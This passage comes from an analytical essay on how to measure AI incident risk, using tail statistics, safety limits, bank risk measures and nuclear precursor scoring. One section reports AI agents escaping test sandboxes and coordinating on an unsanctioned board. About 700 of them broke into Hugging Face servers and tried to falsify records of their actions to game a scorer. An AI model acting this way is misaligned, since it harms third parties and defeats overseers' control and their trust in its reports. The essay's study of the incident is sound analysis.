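Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but these are for disasters that kill around 800 million people. The gap reflects both a different threshold and different forecasters. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate predictions do.

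Slattery (2026), one of the researchers, announced the results in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*. A reader, Vasco Grilo, asked there how much the answers would change if the survey had asked about harm from any source. If the answers barely changed, experts might be blaming AI for dangers that would exist without it. The survey did not include a comparison question that could settle this.

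### Are AI losses heavy-tailed?

Nobody has yet fitted a convincing tail exponent to AI losses. The arguments that these losses are heavy-tailed rely on individual cases, how the industry is organised and mathematics.

The worst event on record tends to get worse as events accumulate, even if the distribution stays the same. In the Pareto example, the typical worst event rises from 63 in the first 100 events to 429 in the first 1,000. This effect could also explain the pattern that Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, see as a sign that the tail is getting heavier. The most serious incidents they cite with advanced AI have gone from a chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025 and 2026. AI of other kinds had also killed people before 2022, as in the Uber test crash of 2018.

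Their argument about shared dependence is stronger. Three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could affect many businesses at once. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If they fail independently, the total loss is usually near $10 million and almost never above $20 million. If they all use the same model and fail together, there is a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. The expected loss is $10 million in both cases, so the average doesn't show the difference. The market share is measured, but any estimate of how often a defect would spread to all users is still a guess.

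Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, argues on purely mathematical grounds that losses from an AI system can have a Pareto-like tail. In the model, some property of the system, such as its computing resources, varies at random. The system does no harm below a threshold and jumps into a harmful state above it.

Whether losses are heavy-tailed depends on how harm changes as a property moves past the threshold. If harm equals 1 divided by the distance past the threshold, it is greatest just past it, and a loss above 100 requires a distance below 0.01. The chance of a loss above *x* is then roughly proportional to 1/*x*, which is a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1 and an infinite mean. In Perrier's main example, harm instead grows with the distance past the threshold. Extreme losses then require extreme values of the property, so the losses are heavy-tailed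 only if the property is. Nobody has measured which case, if either, describes real AI systems.

In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) proposes borrowing loss distributions from similar technologies until enough AI data exist. For a warehouse robot, the analyst might start with failure data from older machines and add a small probability ε that a failure comes from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts choose ε and the shape of the tail by judgement.

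In a model that mixes ordinary failures with rare extreme ones, the analyst assumes the heavy tail rather than estimating it from data. Let ε be the probability that a failure is the rare kind. If an ordinary failure causes a loss of 1 and a rare one causes an average loss of 10,000, the expected loss is about 2 when ε is 0.01% and about 11 when ε is 0.1%. Few experts could reliably tell those two probabilities apart. The model is useful for testing how much the result depends on ε, but its output is not evidence about the true tail.

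### Should unseen events count?

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that records alone give a biased picture of AI risk. They warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future dangers only from past experience. An incident database can't correct this because it contains only what has already happened.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate each scenario's probability and cost. Keeping the groups apart should stop the writers' enthusiasm for a scenario from inflating its probability. In their mathematical model, the process moves events from "unimagined" to "imagined but not yet observed", which under the model's assumptions gives better estimates than the record alone. They think it could also reduce exaggerated fears, because a vague danger may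 look much less likely once someone has to describe how it would happen.

There is a precedent in terrorism insurance. In 2024, a US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The programme specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind, but did not ask how likely such an attack was. Probability is harder to estimate than losses, and a total that included AI catastrophes would depend mostly on it.

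Carpenter and colleagues accept that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the possible outcomes. That is a reason to look beyond recorded incidents, but also to distrust any number that results. Twenty well-written scenarios may cover most of the danger or hardly any of it, and the underwriters cannot tell which.

Weakly supported forecasts can also outweigh documented harm in an index. A 1% chance of a million deaths adds 10,000 expected deaths. Raising the forecast to 2% adds another 10,000, which is probably more than all the deaths recorded in the AI Incident Database. If a regulator halved the number of people harmed by faulty benefits systems or sexual deepfakes, the index would barely change, and a small shift in expert opinion could reverse the improvement.

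Leaving unseen events out of a risk index isn't neutral either, because it treats their probability as zero, which the record doesn't support. The problem comes from combining documented and forecast harm in one sum. An analyst can avoid it by adding up only documented harm, calling the result a measure of recorded harm instead of risk, and publishing forecasts separately with their full range of disagreement.

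## Measures that keep extreme events visible

A thousand small incidents and one disaster can produce the same yearly total. Engineers, banks and nuclear regulators have measures that distinguish the two, but most need better data than AI incident databases contain.

### Exceedance curves

An exceedance curve plots how often events reach or exceed each size of harm. The analyst can draw one from ranked severity levels, without weights. The curves for registers A and B pass through these points.

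| Severity level | Incidents at or above it, A | Incidents at or above it, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

Both curves start at 1,000. A's curve falls tenfold at each level, so it is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. B's curve is above A's at level 2 and then drops to zero. The ranking of A and B depends on the weights because the curves cross.

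B has no incidents at level 3 or above among its 1,000, which by the rule of three is compatible with a true share of up to 0.3%. A's share is 1%, so B's incidents are probably less likely to reach level 3. At level 4, A's share is only 0.1%. If B had the same true share, about 37% of samples of 1,000 incidents would contain none at level 4. The registers are therefore very weak evidence that B is safer from the worst events.

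### Limits on disasters

Safety regulators draw the same curve, with deaths on the horizontal axis and yearly frequency on the vertical axis, and set a limit that the curve should stay below. Under the Dutch guideline for sites that handle dangerous substances, accidents that kill *N* or more members of the public should happen less than 10⁻³/*N*² times a year, for *N* of 10 or more. Britain's Health and Safety Executive instead set a single point, regarding an accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The last column extends that point in proportion to the number of deaths.

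| Deaths | Dutch guideline, at most once in | British point, extended |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 100,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 100 or more | 10 million years | 10,000 years |
| 1,000 or more | 1 billion years | 100,000 years |

The Dutch limit tightens with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident ten times as deadly has to be a hundred times as rare. On the Dutch line, accidents with 100 to 1,000 deaths would kill a tenth as many people per year as accidents with 10 to 100, whereas on the extended British line both groups would kill the same number. The Dutch limit therefore treats a hundred deaths at once as worse than a hundred separate deaths, while a plain sum counts them equally.

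A limit of this kind can reveal a heavy tail that a check on smaller accidents would miss. Suppose accidents with *N* or more deaths happen 10⁻⁴ × *N*^(−1.2) times a year. Accidents with 10 or more deaths then happen once in about 160,000 years, which meets the Dutch guideline. Those with 100 or more happen once in 2.5 million years, four times as often as the guideline allows. Any tail with an exponent below 2 exceeds the guideline at a high enough number of deaths, unless something caps the number first. All the exponents found for wars, nuclear accidents and bank losses were below 2.

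Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander objected in 1997 that such lines can lead to inconsistent decisions. An activity fails if it crosses the line at one point, even if it is far below the line everywhere else. The limit also applies to each site separately. If a regulator treated each AI developer as a site, twenty developers could all pass while the country faced almost twenty times the permitted risk. No incident record is long enough to measure a frequency of once in 10 million years. Chemical engineers estimate it from models of how tanks and valves fail, but AI has no comparable models.

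### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks summarise extreme losses with two numbers. The 99% value at risk is the smallest loss that at least 99% of outcomes don't exceed. The 99% expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes.

For a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a tail exponent α above 1,

value at risk = 0.01^(−1/α)

expected shortfall = value at risk × α/(α − 1).

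With α = 1.2, the value at risk is about 46 and the expected shortfall is six times that, about 278.

Value at risk is a percentile, so an analyst can calculate it from ranked grades. But it doesn't measure how bad the worst 1% of losses are. If every loss above 46 had been a thousand times larger, the value at risk would still be 46.

Its other fault concerns addition. In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath set four conditions for a sensible measure of risk:

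- An activity that always loses at least as much as another is at least as risky.
- Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- Adding a certain loss of $1 adds $1 to the risk.
- The risk of two activities together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks.

Value at risk fails the last of the four conditions, that the combined risk must not exceed the sum of the separate risks. Suppose two AI services each have an independent 0.8% chance per year of causing a $10 million loss. Each is free of losses in more than 99% of years, so each has a 99% value at risk of zero. The chance that at least one fails is about 1.6%, so their combined value at risk is $10 million. A regulator who checked the value at risk of each service separately would find no risk. The expected shortfall is $8 million for each service and about $10.1 million for both together, which is less than the $16 million sum.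 Carlo Acerbi and Dirk Tasche later proved that expected shortfall meets all four conditions.

The difference matters when many businesses depend on the same model. If the 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million, fail independently, the 99% value at risk is $18 million and the expected shortfall is about $19 million. If they all fail together, the expected shortfall is $1 billion, but the value at risk is zero because 99% of years pass without a loss. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) show more generally that when AI agents share a foundation model, adding more agents can't reduce their expected shortfall below a certain floor. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee leave fitting their model to real data as an open problem.

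### Too few events in the tail

Expected shortfall is a good measure of the tail when the distribution is known, but it is very hard to estimate. With 1,000 recorded incidents, the estimate is the average of the worst ten. If each of those ten has its median size under the Pareto distribution above, the estimate is about 127, less than half the true value of 278. If the worst incident is instead as large as it gets in only one sample out of a hundred, the estimate rises to about 1,500. The estimated value at risk varies much less, falling between about 32 and 77 in nine samples out of ten.

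Fitting a curve to the tail makes the estimate smoother, but then the result depends on the fitted exponent.

| Tail exponent | 99% value at risk | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 35 | 150 |
| 1.2 | 46 | 278 |
| 1.1 | 66 | 724 |
| 1.0 | 100 | Infinite |

A database of 1,800 AI incidents is too small to distinguish a tail exponent of 1.3 from one of 1.0, so its expected shortfall could be 150 or infinite.

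Bank regulators have tried to base rules on such estimates. The Basel II rules of 2004 let large banks use their own models to decide how much capital to hold against operational losses, such as fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. The capital had to cover the 99.9% value at risk over one year, a loss that a bank should exceed once in a thousand years. Banks needed only five years of their own loss data, which they supplemented with other banks' losses and hypothetical scenarios.

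In 2016 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes these rules, proposed withdrawing the models. It found them too complex, and banks' modelling choices differed too much for anyone to compare the results. The final rules of 2017 replaced the models with a formula based on the size of a bank's business, multiplied by a factor that depends on its average losses over ten years. The factor rises slowly, so if a bank's average losses start at the norm and grow tenfold, its required capital only roughly doubles. National regulators can switch the factor off.

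In the same year that it proposed dropping these models, the Committee moved market risk from value at risk to expected shortfall. The two decisions are consistent because banks have prices for every trading day but data on only a handful of huge frauds. Data on AI incidents are more like the fraud data, and AI systems change faster than banks do. Because of this faster change, Trout and colleagues expect insurers' loss models to lag permanently behind AI agents, and they recommend catastrophe scenarios and tests of the systems themselves. An analyst could still publish an expected shortfall for AI incidents, but only as a range across plausible exponents.

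### How close an event came

Another way to learn about rare disasters is to study events that could have become disasters. A review committee recommended this to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1978. The NRC set up its precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

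The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Contractors review the 100 to 200 event reports that plants file each year and screen out about 85%. For the rest, analysts mark the failed equipment as failed in a computer model of the plant and calculate the probability of damage to the reactor core. If something set off the event, such as a power cut, the score is the probability of core damage given what happened. If equipment was merely broken for a while, the score is the increase in that probability over the period.

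Suppose a plant loses outside power. It has two backup generators, each with a 5% chance of failing, and if both fail the crew has a 10% chance of not restoring power in time. The probability of core damage is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 4,000. If one generator is already out for repairs, the probability is 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 200, so the same power cut counts twenty times as much.

The NRC classes an event as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it scores at least one in a thousand. In 2002, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cracked nozzles, a degraded reactor vessel head and other faults, and the NRC scored the event at 6 in 1,000. A scale of realised harm would have put it near the bottom because the core was never damaged.

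Because these scores are probabilities, they have a true zero, and their sum is roughly the expected number of core-damage accidents. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), two of the 74 precursors at plants from 2015 to 2024 account for about 65% of the combined risk, although they make up less than 3% of a plain count.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* gives the number of events above each threshold from 1969 to 2005, so its figures already have the form of an exceedance curve.

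| Probability of core damage above | Events |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 262 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 237 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 166 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| 1 in 100 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 3 |

These thresholds alone imply that the top three events carry at least 35% of the combined score, and possibly as much as 98%.

The NRC found no significant trend in the combined risk from 2015 to 2024 (p = 0.7). It takes the lack of rising trends across all its precursor measures as a sign that its oversight still works. The combined risk is weak evidence for this, because two events dominate the figure and would make a real change hard to detect.

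The scores also involve more judgement than their precision suggests. Not all the plant models included earthquakes until the end of 2017 or high winds until 2020, and most still leave out fires and floods inside the plant, so analysts assess those hazards partly by judgement. Eight of the ten precursors from 2024 came from inspection findings. For these, the programme normally adopts a colour rating as the official result, and the most common colour, white, covers a tenfold range of probability. To guard against bad judgement, a second analyst reviews every potential precursor, and the plant's operator gets 30 days to comment on each confirmed one. European aviation's risk scheme also scores how close an event came to an accident, but it uses fixed weights for barriers instead of a model of the particular system.

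### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws, some of them escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.

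The realised harm was fairly small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but the company was still checking whether customers' or partners' data had been affected. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one.

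Responding to the attack also cost money. METR's investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days, and both companies brought in outside specialists. If response costs count, the financial loss would probably be level 2 or 3 on MIT FutureTech's scale.

To score the potential harm as the NRC would, an analyst would take what the agents did as given and estimate the probability that it would have led to something much worse. Suppose the worse outcome is agents hiding malicious code in popular models on the platform, causing $10 billion in damage. An analyst who put the chance of this at 1 in 100 would score the event at $100 million, while one who put it at 1 in 10,000 would score it at $1 million. A nuclear analyst could run the plant model to narrow that gap, but no such model exists for AI agents. METR's agreed scope also left out the two questions that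 would help most: how far the security compromise went, and whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

Specialists interpret the event very differently. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier, according to *Alone again facing the possibility of AI takeover*. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* took a calmer view while OpenAI was still investigating. It noted that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and it described the techniques, but not the autonomy, as mundane.

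Much of this disagreement is about which facts of the event to hold fixed. If the agents' motive is held fixed, the potential harm looks modest, because they had little reason to sabotage public models. If the motive can vary, the agents could have done enormous damage with the same access and coordination. If the analyst also allows for more capable future models, they are estimating how dangerous the next event might be rather than how close this one came to disaster.

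A potential-severity score for an AI incident is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst states which outcome they imagined and which circumstances they held fixed. Two people should score each incident independently, and the database should publish both scores. It should also exclude these scores from totals of actual losses. Otherwise, a single $100 million estimate of potential loss for Hugging Face would count as much as about 7,700 scams like the one in Washington.

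### Events that always count

Some events call for a response before anyone has graded their severity. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild poliovirus, or a new subtype of human influenza.

Gomez and colleagues modelled part of their escalation procedure on this list. They argue that a trigger without confirmed harm makes sense when there is little time to act, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when nobody can see both the danger and the resulting harm. For example, a developer might notice that someone has stolen its model's weights but never learn what the thief did with them.

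The Hugging Face break-in would probably meet their trigger for loss of control, but it wouldn't meet the loss-of-control test in California's SB 53, which requires death or bodily injury. The law's clause on deceiving the developer is a closer fit, because the agents worked on ways to falsify records of their actions. But where METR could see the agents' reasoning about this, they were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people, so lawyers could argue about whether the clause applies.

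A list of triggers covers only dangers that somebody has thought of. Covid-19 was a new disease and wasn't on the WHO's list. For such cases, the regulations require officials to answer four questions about the event, such as whether it is unusual and whether it could spread internationally. Officials must report the event if at least two answers are yes. An AI list would need a similar rule for incidents it doesn't cover.

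Triggers can also fire too often. Before its Hugging Face investigation, METR had documented dozens of other incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Someone then has to decide which incidents are the most serious, so a trigger sometimes only postpones severity grading.

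### A separate count of the worst events

The simplest measure is to publish the number of top-level events next to any total. The NRC must report each year to Congress on "abnormal occurrences", events it considers significant for public health or safety. None happened at commercial nuclear plants in fiscal year 2025, according to a Federal Register notice (2026). Publishing the zero is useful because it shows readers that the NRC checked for such events.

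The oil and gas producers' trade association publishes a supplement to its *Safety performance indicators* (2026) with companies' own accounts of "high potential" events, which could have been much worse. An AI incident database could likewise list every incident at severity level 4 or above and, separately, every incident whose potential severity was that high.

Counts of top-level events are too small to show trends. If these events average two per year and the underlying risk stays constant, about one year in seven will have none and about one in seven will have four or more. The descriptions of the events are therefore more useful than the count, which also depends on the threshold for the top level.

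### The case for one figure

These measures give a regulator several numbers but no rule for combining them. Suppose an agency can afford one of two programmes. The first would prevent 1,000 scams of $13,000 each, or $13 million in losses. The second would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion failure from 1% to 0.9%, which is worth $10 million on average. The agency would choose the second programme if it counted top-level events, but the first, by a small margin, if it compared expected losses.

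The agency has to choose between the programmes, and its choice implies a weight for disasters even if nobody writes it down. Publishing a single figure with its weights at least lets critics see the trade-off and dispute it, which is a strong argument for combining harms when there is a decision to make. It also shows that this decision is sensitive to the risk estimate, because the ranking reverses if the second programme cuts the chance of disaster to 0.8% instead.

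Publishing several indicators also makes selective reporting easier. If ten indicators were each equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all ten would get worse in only one year out of 1,024. In every other year, a minister or company could find at least one improvement to announce. Publishing ten measures therefore doesn't guarantee candour unless the publisher fixes the list in advance and reports all of them every year.

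But a single figure can be just as selective, because somebody chose its weights and readers can't tell from the total how much the most extreme events contributed. The NRC's index, which adds up the risk from every precursor, largely avoids this problem because the annual report also states how much of the sum comes from the two largest. An AI index could do the same by publishing the share of its total that comes from its worst incident. For register A, that share is 0.4% with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 91% with weights that rise a hundredfold per level.
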